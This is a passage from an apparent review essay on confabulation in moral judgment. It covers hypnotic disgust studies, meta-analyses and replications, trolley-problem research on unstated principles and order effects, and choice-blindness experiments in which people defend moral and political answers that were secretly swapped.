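Some people condemned Dan anyway. His average wrongness rating rose from 3 to 14 when the trigger word was present, and his disgust rating from 2 to 21. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." Another said the story brought back bad memories of high school and called Dan a "popularity-seeking snob". Several said only that it was weird and disgusting, or that they didn't know why it was wrong.

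The people who condemned Julie and Mark gave similar answers, but nobody could tell whether their condemnation or their expectation of harm came first. With Dan, the order is clear because people who read the same story without their trigger word saw almost nothing wrong with him. The suspicion that he was up to something must therefore have come from the disgust or from the verdict it produced. If the participant believed what he wrote, this is confabulation about a moral judgment.

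But an average of 14 out of 100 is still close to "not at all wrong", and Wheatley and Haidt don't report how many people condemned Dan or how many invented a reason. The most explicit description of inventing one came from a participant who had *not* forgotten the instruction. This participant knew about the word, felt disgusted anyway, and "would wonder why and then make up a reason to be disgusted". The participant admitted making up the reason, so this hardly counts as a sincere mistake.

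The other stories are also less troubling for moral reasoning than Dan's. Someone who rated the congressman 91 and explained that bribery is corrupt would have left out the trigger word but been right about most of what caused the rating, since people without the trigger word gave him 79.

### Choosing between identical stockings

Wheatley and Haidt's result fits a general claim that psychologists had been arguing about for almost thirty years. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that when people explain their own judgments and choices, they usually infer a plausible cause rather than observe the real one.

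In their best-known demonstration, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson ran a supposed consumer survey in a shop, asking 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody who explained their choice mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

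Nisbett and Wilson suggest that knit, sheerness and weave sound like reasons for liking stockings, while position on a table does not. They think people ask themselves why someone would like this sort of thing, check that nothing obvious rules the answer out, and report it. The answer feels like introspection, and it is correct whenever the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

One piece of evidence is that outsiders give the same explanations as the people who made the judgments. In a study that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, women read the application of someone who wanted to work as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings.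 For her intelligence, these estimates matched the real effects almost perfectly (a correlation of .94). For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the correlations ranged from -.31 to .14, which is no better than guessing. Observers who only heard a summary of the details, and never saw the application, were as accurate as the participants on each trait.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person should count as aware of a cause only if her report is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Dana may well be right about why she condemned Robert, but her explanation would do poorly on this test, because anyone who heard about the promise would guess that she objected to his breaking it.

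Two of Nisbett and Wilson's other examples are closer to moral life. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger who seems to be in trouble when more bystanders are present, but their participants always denied that the bystanders had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also showed people an interview with a teacher who was either friendly or cold. His looks, mannerisms and accent were much the same in both versions, but most people who saw the cold version found these traits irritating. They insisted that the traits had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had caused the irritation.

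Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits of this evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they added that their own predictions about which influences would matter were mostly wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In some studies the hidden influence may have been only one of several causes, so people who named something else may have named a more important one. The questions also came after the choice, so people trained to watch their own thinking as it happened might have done better.

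Philosophers still dispute what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection should be expected to reveal in this case. A shopper may be right that she chose a pair because it looked sheerer to her, but not know that it looked sheerer because it was on the right. Her report would then be accurate but leave out what had shaped her thinking. The same could be true of the participant who called Dan snobbish, since he presumably did see him that way.

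### Does disgust really make people judge more harshly?

Wheatley and Haidt's experiments led many researchers to test *incidental* disgust, which is disgust whose source is unrelated to the act being judged. They sprayed a foul smell, sat people at filthy desks, showed them a scene from *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a revolting toilet, or gave them something bitter to drink. Many of these researchers reported that participants made harsher moral judgments.

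Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 of these experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They expressed each result as *d*, the difference between the disgusted group and the comparison group in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small.

| Experiments | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
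| Published | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished | 0.03 | -0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | -0.01 | -0.12 to 0.10 |

The correction accounts for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Results from small experiments vary widely, so a complete set should include about as many that underestimate the true effect as overestimate it. The published disgust studies included few small experiments with low estimates. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin used a standard procedure to estimate that ten were missing. When they added estimated results for those ten and recalculated, the effect disappeared. This procedure is rough, because small experiments can produce larger effects for other reasons, such as stronger methods of inducing disgust. But the unpublished experiments that Landy and Goodwin obtained also showed an average effect close to zero.

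Even the uncorrected figure may be too high. Someone who watches the toilet scene may disapprove of the addict, and someone at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. Either reaction could make later judgments harsher even if disgust had no effect. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit. An effect of that size would explain about 0.3% of the variation in moral judgments, and an experiment with two separate groups would need roughly 2,600 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

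The hypnosis experiments had larger effects than this, 0.53 and 0.25 by Landy and Goodwin's calculation. But they are the only two hypnosis experiments in the collection, and they had only 108 participants in total. The closest thing to an independent test is a 2011 study by David and Olatunji, who used repeated pairings instead of hypnosis to make the word *part* disgusting. Their participants did not judge stories containing the word to be any more wrong.

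Hypnosis may work where other ways of inducing disgust fail, because the pang comes in the middle of the story and seems like a reaction to it. When disgust comes from a bad smell, people can more easily attribute it to the room. The experiments also used people selected because they respond well to suggestion, so a real effect in them might be weaker in everybody else.

Taste and smell produced the largest effects in Landy and Goodwin's analysis, averaging 0.37. In a 2011 taste experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz with 57 participants, those who drank something bitter judged six acts more harshly than those who drank something sweet or neutral. Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment across many laboratories in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2020). According to the open-science group FORRT's replication record, some of the new estimates pointed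 in the opposite direction, every confidence interval included zero, and the statistical evidence favoured no effect over the original finding.

People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) combined 512 results from more than 72,000 people and found a correlation of .23. But this doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness. Landy and Goodwin point out that strict people may feel disgust more often because they notice other people's poor hygiene more, and that political conservatism is correlated with both disgust sensitivity and harsh judgment.

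So there is little reason to think that passing disgust from an unrelated source much affects what people condemn. That weakens one of the main experimental supports for Haidt's model, but it doesn't refute the model. The intuitions in his model are reactions to the act itself, and they may involve anger, sympathy, or hardly any feeling. Landy and Goodwin acknowledge that feelings the experimenters never manipulated could still be the main influence on moral judgments.

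### Clean hands

Related research suggested that cleanliness makes people more lenient. In Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008), *With a Clean Conscience*, participants found certain acts less wrong after the researchers had brought cleanliness to mind, or after participants had watched a disgusting film and then washed their hands. The hand-washing experiment had 43 participants. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated it in 2014 with 126 participants, enough for a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, and found no difference.

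Simone Schnall objected to the replication in a post that SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, republished. For 10 of the 12 items, the most common answer was the top of the scale, so people who might have judged more harshly had no way to show it. She also counted seven successful demonstrations of the effect that used the original methods.

Her first point is fair, but it could only make the replication uninformative and doesn't support the original finding. Of the seven successes, two were the original experiments, three were then-unpublished studies by Schnall and a collaborator, and two were by an independent researcher. Landy and Goodwin also report that when experimenters compared people made to feel clean with an ordinary comparison group, the clean people usually judged *more* harshly, so even the direction of the effect is in doubt.

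### Evidence that people know why they chose

Newer evidence on the accuracy of introspection also challenges Nisbett and Wilson's view. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In the main task, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed on nine features (for homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic). They also reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers used statistical models to estimate the real weights from the choices and compared these estimates with the reports.

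The reports were quite accurate. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. In the studies of homes, about half of the participants had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had used a shortcut. Those who had used a given shortcut were only about twice as likely to say they had used it as those who had not.

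Morris and colleagues also applied the test that Nisbett and Wilson had recommended. They showed other people a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights accurately. Participants knew their own weights better than the observers did, even though the observers had much more information than the summaries in Nisbett's study provided. Participants were also more accurate than a group of decision scientists had predicted.

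One likely reason the results differed so much from those of 1977 is that the early studies of such choices assumed everyone weighs up all the features in the same way. Morris and colleagues criticize this assumption, since most of their own participants took shortcuts. The kind of influence probably mattered too, because all nine features were in plain view and made sense as reasons for choosing a home. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted accurate reports in exactly those conditions, but they had not predicted that people would be more accurate than outside observers.

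The result also does not extend to every kind of choice. In a student thesis on food, Farber (2026) had 471 people each make 27 choices between items that varied on nine features. Only 12.9% gave their top ranking to the feature that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. But with so few choices per person, the estimates of what mattered most must have been noisy, which would make even accurate reports look wrong.

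### What a planted cause can prove

Judgments about homes and snacks aren't moral judgments, and people have more reason to deceive themselves about why they condemned a colleague than about why they liked a kitchen. Dana, for example, would probably rather believe that she objects to broken promises than that she dislikes Robert. So people who accurately report why they liked a home may still misreport why they blamed someone.

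The confabulation experiments have the opposite limitation. They show that people can readily give reasons for a judgment without knowing why they made it. But, as Fine argued, they cannot show that moral reasons in general are invented. They don't measure how often people invent their reasons.

Wheatley and Haidt's participants could not have known about the trigger word, because the researchers had told them to forget it and then excluded the people who remembered. The experiment therefore shows only that people can miss an influence designed to escape notice. The same limit applies to experiments that secretly swap a person's survey answers, and to those that plant a hint in a language model's question and find that the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

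To estimate how often ordinary moral explanations are wrong, researchers would need to start from ordinary judgments and identify their causes independently of the explanations. Morris and colleagues' method could be adapted for this. Dana could judge a hundred short accounts of office gossip that varied in whether there had been a promise, whether anyone was hurt and whether the gossip was someone she liked, and then say how much each factor had mattered to her. But after a few dozen accounts she would probably notice that her friends kept appearing and start correcting for favoritism. Her report might then be accurate about those hundred judgments but a poor guide to what had influenced her judgment of Robert at lunch.

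## Trolley cases and the principles people follow without stating them

Psychologists can test whether a feature of a story affects people's moral judgments by comparing judgments of two versions that differ only in that feature. This doesn't require many judgments from each person. Many such studies use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several, because philosophers had already developed closely matched cases.

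### The switch and the footbridge

The best-known of these cases make up the trolley problem, which philosophers trace to a 1967 article by Philippa Foot. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) presented two of them to visitors to a Harvard website. In the first, Denise is a passenger on a train whose brakes have failed and driver has fainted. Five people on the track ahead cannot get out of the way, but Denise can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, Frank is on a footbridge when a runaway train approaches five people. He can stop it only by shoving a large man with a backpack onto the track, because nothing else available is heavy enough.

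In both cases one person dies and five live, but 89% of those who judged Denise's case first said she may turn the train, while only 11% of those who judged Frank's case first said he may shove the man. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part in the study, though most were American. The gap appeared in every group large enough to test, and people who had studied moral philosophy gave almost the same verdicts as people who had not.

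The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, under which causing harm for a greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the means to that good. Denise's plan would work even if the side track were empty, whereas Frank's plan needs the man's body to stop the train. But the cases also differ in that Frank touches his victim and endangers someone who was safe, whereas Denise redirects an existing threat.

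So the researchers wrote another pair of cases in which both men do the same thing. Ned can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where a heavy man will slow it down and give the five time to escape. Oscar can throw the same switch, but a heavy object will slow the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. 56% of people said that Ned may throw the switch, and 72% said that Oscar may. The doctrine does seem to influence verdicts, but this 16-point gap is far smaller than the 78-point gap between Denise and Frank.

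Most people could not explain why they judged the two cases differently. The researchers examined the answers of 597 people who had said that Denise could turn the train but Frank could not shove the man. They accepted any answer that based the verdicts on a factual difference between the cases, whether or not the difference seemed morally important. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or added an assumption to the story, such as that a man's body cannot stop a train. Of the remaining 330 answers, 70% gave no such difference. Some people said they had a gut feeling. Others said that saving more lives mattered in one case and that killing was wrong in the other, without explaining why the same reasoning did not apply to both.

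Many of the 267 excluded answers may have been honest. Royzman's students did not believe that Julie and Mark came to no harm, and someone who doubts that a body can stop a train has a good reason to forbid the shove. If all 267 answers were true explanations, about 61% of the 597 people would have known why their verdicts differed. The real share must be lower because some of the 267 answers were blank, but we can't tell from the study how much lower.

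Only 5.8% of people judged the Ned and Oscar cases differently when they saw both in one sitting, so the researchers had to contact people again, an average of 20 weeks later. In this follow-up, 68 people gave different verdicts on the two cases. The researchers could use only 23 of their explanations, and three of those named a relevant difference.

### Three distinctions, tested separately

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) used the same method to compare three distinctions. People may judge harm as worse when someone causes it by acting rather than by failing to act, when it is the means to a goal rather than a side effect, and when it involves physical contact.

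Variations on one of their cases illustrate all three principles. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Jeff declines to pull a lever that would keep the man from falling, so he differs from Evan only by not acting. Frank pushes the man with his hands, which adds physical contact. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man onto that track, so the death is a side effect of saving the five.

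The researchers built 18 such pairs, six for each distinction. Online, 332 people rated every case on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), with 4 meaning permissible. Each person then saw, side by side, up to five pairs in which their ratings had matched the distinction's prediction, and explained why they had judged one case more permissible than the other.

| | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
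|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in ratings, smallest and largest of six pairs | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.10 to 1.07 |
| Explanation could account for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Said they were unsure or could not explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that the cases differed morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a mistake or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. Averages do not show how many people followed each distinction. The percentages are of the 526 usable explanations, and one explanation could fall into several categories.

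Cushman and colleagues conclude that people follow the means distinction without being able to put it into words. About a third of the explanations were adequate, and many people seemed baffled by their own ratings, saying they must have clicked the wrong button or assuming the victim would survive when the story said he would not. Some may really have misclicked, but if misclicks were equally likely in every case, people would have blamed them equally often for all three distinctions. Instead, these excuses followed 9% of the ratings that fitted the means distinction and 5% of those that fitted the action distinction. This is suggestive at best, because close cases may produce more careless ratings.

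The results for contact were different: people could usually see that one man pushed and the other pulled a lever, but many rejected this as a reason for judging the cases differently. One participant guessed that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, but added, "that view is hard to justify now". People who had consciously reasoned from a rule about touching would be unlikely to reject it a few minutes later. More likely, contact influenced these participants' verdicts, and they noticed it only when they compared the two texts.

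The same could be true of the action distinction. People's explanations were right 81% of the time, as one would expect whether they reasoned from the rule that killing is worse than letting die or felt the difference first and found the rule afterwards. Anyone who read the two scenarios could have guessed the rule, so these explanations would fail Nisbett and Wilson's test, which requires them to be more accurate than an outsider's. Cushman and colleagues accept that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at showing that it happened.

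They also point out that they asked an easier question than Haidt did. Their participants only had to state the rule their verdicts followed, whereas Haidt asked why sibling incest is wrong, which is like asking why it is worse to kill than to let die.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Professional philosophers debate the doctrine of double effect, so they should be the people most likely to judge by stated principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by varying the order in which philosophers, other academics and people outside universities read the cases.

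People who judge the push first tend to call it bad and then rate the switch about equally bad. People who judge the switch first tend to find it acceptable but still condemn the push. Among philosophers, 73% rated the two cases the same when the push came first and 54% when the switch came first. The figures for other academics were 71% and 55%, so philosophical training made no real difference.

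At the end, the researchers asked whether it is worse to use a person's death as a means to save others than to cause it as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who had judged the switch case first said it is worse, compared with 46% of those who had judged the push case first. The researchers also varied the order of cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl. When both orders encouraged people to tell the cases apart, 70% of philosophers said that using a death as a means is worse, compared with 28% when both orders discouraged it. Even among ethics specialists with doctorates, the figures were 62% and 29%.

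Non-philosophers' views of the doctrine did not vary with their verdicts in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not connect the abstract question with the stories. He thinks philosophers are better than other people at finding principles to support verdicts they have already reached, but no better at judging cases by their principles.

One reader of Schwitzgebel's post objected that choosing a principle after the verdict is no mistake, because many philosophers test principles against their verdicts on particular cases and accept the ones that fit. Schwitzgebel agrees that a principle reached this way may be true and well defended. He objects that the order of the cases influenced the verdicts, since nobody thinks the order is a reason for a verdict.

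The second study gives a stronger result for verdicts and a weaker one for principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They told half of the participants to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. On average, participants rated the badness of the switch case 3.2 out of 7 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The order effect was about as large for philosophers as for the others, and the instruction to reflect did not reduce it.

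The philosopher Regina Rini had argued that people who know these cases well should be able to repeat the answers they have always given, whatever order the cases come in. The 2015 study therefore asked participants about their background. Of the philosophers, 40% said that they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine, and 20% claimed expertise. The order affected these philosophers at least as much as the others, so they may not have known how unstable their opinions were.

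But the shift in principles did not appear again. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after judging the switch first and 62% after judging it second, a slight difference in the opposite direction. The sample was large enough to make a 16-point shift like the one in 2012 very unlikely under the new conditions. Unlike in the original study, half of the philosophers had to reflect, and the moral luck cases were gone. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, too few to show whether the earlier effect was real. The finding that philosophers adjust their principles to the order of the cases therefore rests mainly on the 2012 study.

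The 2015 study did find a subtler mismatch. Some participants judged a version in which the man falls through a trapdoor instead of being pushed. The doctrine of double effect treats these cases alike, because the man's death is the means in both. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers who had read about the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had read about the trapdoor. The push bothered people more, and some seem to have adopted a principle about means and side effects to explain a reaction to physical contact. Philosophers showed a similar gap, 63% against 57%, but it could have been due to chance.

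### Who the victim is

Changing the identity of the victim can also change which principle people apply. In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles* (2009), Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro, David Tannenbaum and Peter Ditto asked Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one man to save many people. The man had either a stereotypically black name or a stereotypically white one. Liberals were more willing to accept the sacrifice when the name was white, while conservatives showed no such difference. In another study, conservatives accepted unintended civilian deaths more readily when the dead were Iraqis than when they were Americans, but liberals did not.

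These participants could hardly have defended a rule that one man's life counts for less because of his name, so they appealed to a general principle, about either the greater good or the wrongness of killing. When liberals judged both versions in turn, the name influenced their first verdict, and they gave the same verdict on the second version. A principle that someone picked for a bad reason may therefore determine her next judgment. Alternatively, the participants may have noticed what the researchers had changed and not wanted to look prejudiced.

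### Fitted principles or unstated rules

One interpretation of these studies is that people reach a verdict in some other way and then fit a principle to it. If so, anything that changes the verdict, even an irrelevant factor, should also change the principle, and people should accept a principle that doesn't match what influenced their verdict. The 2012 result for philosophers, the non-philosophers' reaction to the push and the findings about victims' names all support this interpretation, although the failure to replicate the 2012 shift counts against it.

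The other interpretation is that a rule guides the verdict, but people cannot put it into words. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, compare moral judgment to grammar, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. English speakers say "a big red ball" and notice that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. If moral judgment works like this, verdicts should follow the same distinctions across stories and groups of people, and studying the rule should make people better at stating it without changing their verdicts. The web study found roughly this. Of the people who had read moral philosophy, 41% could explain their verdicts on Denise and Frank, compared with 27% of the others, but the two groups' verdicts were almost identical.

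The two interpretations are compatible, because a hidden rule could produce the verdict and a person could then fit a different principle to it. On both, Haidt is right that conscious reasoning often comes after the verdict, but if there are hidden rules, the intuition is more than a flash of feeling. Ned and Oscar do the same thing with the same switch, so a theory that only distinguishes hands-on harm from harm at a distance cannot explain why people judge them differently. People could take as long as they liked in both web studies, so they may also have deliberated somewhat. Researchers try to control this with time pressure or distracting tasks.

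These unstated rules may not be specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect also affect how people understand events in non-moral terms, and that this helps explain why the distinctions affect moral judgment. People may condemn Evan more than Dennis because of how they ordinarily interpret someone's intentions.

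Order effects are hard to explain with a fixed rule, since a rule that separates pushing someone from flipping a switch should apply in either order. A rule could still be one influence among several, competing with a wish to treat similar cases alike. That would explain why so few people judged the Ned and Oscar cases differently in one sitting, and why many more did when the cases came months apart.

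People seem able to state a rule only if they notice the feature it is based on and regard that feature as a respectable reason. Acting and failing to act are easy to tell apart, and many people already believe that killing is worse than letting die. Contact is just as easy to notice but sounds like a poor reason, much as the position of a pair of stockings on a table did to Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. To notice the difference between a means and a side effect, people have to imagine the case without the victim and ask whether the plan would still work. Cushman and colleagues suggest that this difference is less salient than contact, but they did not test the idea.

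## Choice blindness, or defending a moral opinion one did not give

In the trolley studies, people sometimes defended their own verdicts with principles that had not produced them. A research group at Lund University in Sweden secretly replaced people's answers and then asked them to explain the replacements. Someone who explains a replaced answer cannot be reporting how she reached it, because she gave a different answer.

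Psychologists call it choice blindness when a person doesn't notice that their answer has been swapped for a different one. Researchers have since tried similar swaps on people who rate AI-written text and on language models.

### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Three times with each participant, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

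People noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and the figure was still no more than 26% after counting everyone who said in a later interview that they had noticed. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones given when there was no swap. Some explanations were certainly invented, because they mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. Others fitted the original choice, as when one person holding a picture of a solemn woman gave her smile as the reason for choosing her.

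### The glued survey page

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested for choice blindness in moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a clipboard from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 people, the statements were general principles, such as whether an act that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The other 79 rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

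The researchers printed some of the statements on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. The slip covered versions of the same statements with the opposite meaning. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard to continue, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off. When she turned back to the first page, her ratings were next to the reversed statements. If she had completely agreed that surveillance ought to be forbidden, she now appeared to completely agree that it ought to be permitted.

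The researcher asked the participant to read aloud three of her answers, two of which had been reversed. He repeated each position as a question ("so you do agree that...?") and asked her to explain it.

Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed issues. Some others said during the debriefing that something had felt wrong, which brings the totals to 44% and 50%. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who noticed a reversal assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

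To check whether participants argued for the reversed ratings or merely accepted them, three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers and estimated each speaker's position on the same 9-point scale. Their estimates correlated with the reversed ratings at .71, about as well as with the unaltered ratings (.59). People argued more strongly for reversed answers that were more extreme. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the original answer.

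People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, especially for the current issues. Yet participants missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral opinions in general as strong noticed no more reversals than anyone else. The effect of strength is hard to interpret, since people with extreme views may have noticed more because their answers had changed more. Reversing a 9 turns it into a 1, while reversing a 6 only turns it into a 4.

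Hall and colleagues thought their results were a problem for Haidt as well as for his opponents. The arguments participants invented fit his claim that reasoning usually follows the verdict. But if a gut feeling had produced the original answer, the reversed one should have felt wrong, and participants reported no such feeling for about half of the swaps.

Haidt has a reasonable answer to this. He expects reasoning to matter more when intuitions are weak, and a statement about internet surveillance probably provokes less feeling than the story of Julie and Mark. The survey issues also have familiar arguments on both sides, so a participant who defends surveillance after opposing it may be giving reasons she finds persuasive, even though they did not produce her original answer.

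### From altered answers to voting intentions

The researchers revealed the trick to the park participants straight after the interview, so nobody could tell whether their new opinions would have lasted. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) tested whether altered answers could influence a decision made a few minutes later. Near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign, the researchers asked people which of the two main coalitions they intended to vote for and how certain they were. Participants then answered 12 questions on which the coalitions disagreed, including petrol taxes and unemployment benefits.

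While each of 113 participants filled in a form, the experimenter filled in an identical one with answers that favoured the other side, then covered the original answers with it. When he asked participants to explain altered answers, they corrected 22% of them. He added up the answers in front of them, and 92% accepted a total that contradicted their original voting intention. When they marked their voting intention again on a 100-millimetre line, it had moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the false total. It moved by less than 2 millimetres among 47 people whose answers the experimenter had not altered.

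The paper's headline result is that 48% of participants were willing to consider switching coalitions, while polls put the share of undecided voters at about 10%. But that figure includes people who were undecided from the start. Only 10% of participants changed sides, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and got a different result. In Buenos Aires, 56 participants noticed 40% of the altered answers, and most defended at least one. None of those who had a preferred candidate abandoned him. In an online version with about 3,100 people, the researchers said that an algorithm had placed participants' opinions closer to the candidate they opposed. Five per cent of those with altered answers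 changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Argentine participants mostly explained that they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. Some Swedes who had resisted the false total also cited their political identity. So people can defend a swapped opinion without letting it affect a decision they care about. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

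### A week later

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues ran the same experiment twice at Lund University, with 140 and then 232 people. Participants used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a line. The software then displayed four of the answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint. The researchers waited a week before telling participants about the altered answers.

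Half of the participants had to read each answer aloud and say what position it expressed. The other half also had to explain why they held that position. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a button. Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more about a week later.

They accepted about half of the altered answers. On those issues, their opinions had moved towards the false answer, and the movement was larger among people who had explained it. These are the combined estimates from both experiments, on a 100-millimetre scale:

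| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only acknowledged the false answer | about 20 mm | about 10 mm |
| Also gave reasons for it | about 30 mm | about 20 mm |

Opinions on unaltered statements hardly moved. After a week, participants were still on the false side of the midpoint for 41% of the altered answers they had accepted in the first experiment and 47% in the second. The figures for unaltered answers were 12% and 17%. The researchers had not raised the issues with them during that week. They did not follow anyone for longer, and they note that in an earlier experiment with faces, a change in preferences had disappeared after a week.

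Whether giving reasons caused the extra movement is less certain. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones, 53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second. Explaining may therefore have removed people with firmer opinions from the comparison, leaving those who were easier to move. Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, giving reasons added only about 3 millimetres of movement a few minutes later, which was not statistically significant in either experiment.

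Some evidence suggests that the groups did not differ only in how firmly they held their opinions. In the first experiment, people's initial confidence in an opinion did not predict how far it moved. In the second, people who took longer over an answer before correcting it also moved slightly towards the false position. The researchers had the impression that these participants often began to argue for the false answer before changing their minds. But among people who accepted the false answer, those who talked for longer did not move further.

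The effect of the false answer itself is easier to establish, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. A week after a single brief exchange, opinions were modestly closer to the false answer on average, by about 5 millimetres in the first experiment and 7 millimetres in the second, compared with opinions on unaltered answers. These averages include the altered answers that participants corrected.

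The statements were about policies, such as whether the state should take over schools from local councils. We can only guess whether a moral judgment of someone's conduct would change in the same way.

### Did people really fail to notice?

How often people notice a swap varies a lot between studies, partly because the researchers counted differently.

| Experiment | What the researchers swapped | Share of swaps that people noticed |
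|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Chosen photographs | 13% at once, at most 26% counting later claims |
| Hall and colleagues, park survey | Moral principles | 34% at once, 44% in all |
| Hall and colleagues, park survey | Current moral issues | 49% at once, 50% in all |
| Hall and colleagues, election survey | Political answers that people had to explain | 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | Political answers | 40% |
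| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Political answers | 45% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, two experiments | Political answers | 48% and 50% |

Some participants may have noticed a changed answer and kept quiet out of politeness. This is a reasonable concern, because Royzman's students gave up good reasons when an interviewer argued with them. But the Lund interviewers did not argue, and they said beforehand that they would not judge anyone's opinions. Participants who noticed a change could also say they had marked the wrong box.

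In the debriefing after the park survey, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and finally showed how the trick worked, which gave anyone embarrassed at having been fooled a motive to claim to have noticed. Petter Johansson also told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the face study had ruled out fear of speaking up. The Argentine online survey is better evidence that people weren't just being polite, because it had no interviewer and they still let 55% of the altered answers stand, though some may have been clicking through without much attention.

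Misreading is another possible explanation. Participants could have mistaken the reversed statement for the original, but in the park survey they read it aloud, heard the interviewer repeat the position, and then argued for it. They could also have misread the statement the first time, so the reversed answer might be closer to their real opinion. If this had happened often, participants would also have argued against many of their unaltered answers, but the raters found that they mostly supported those answers.

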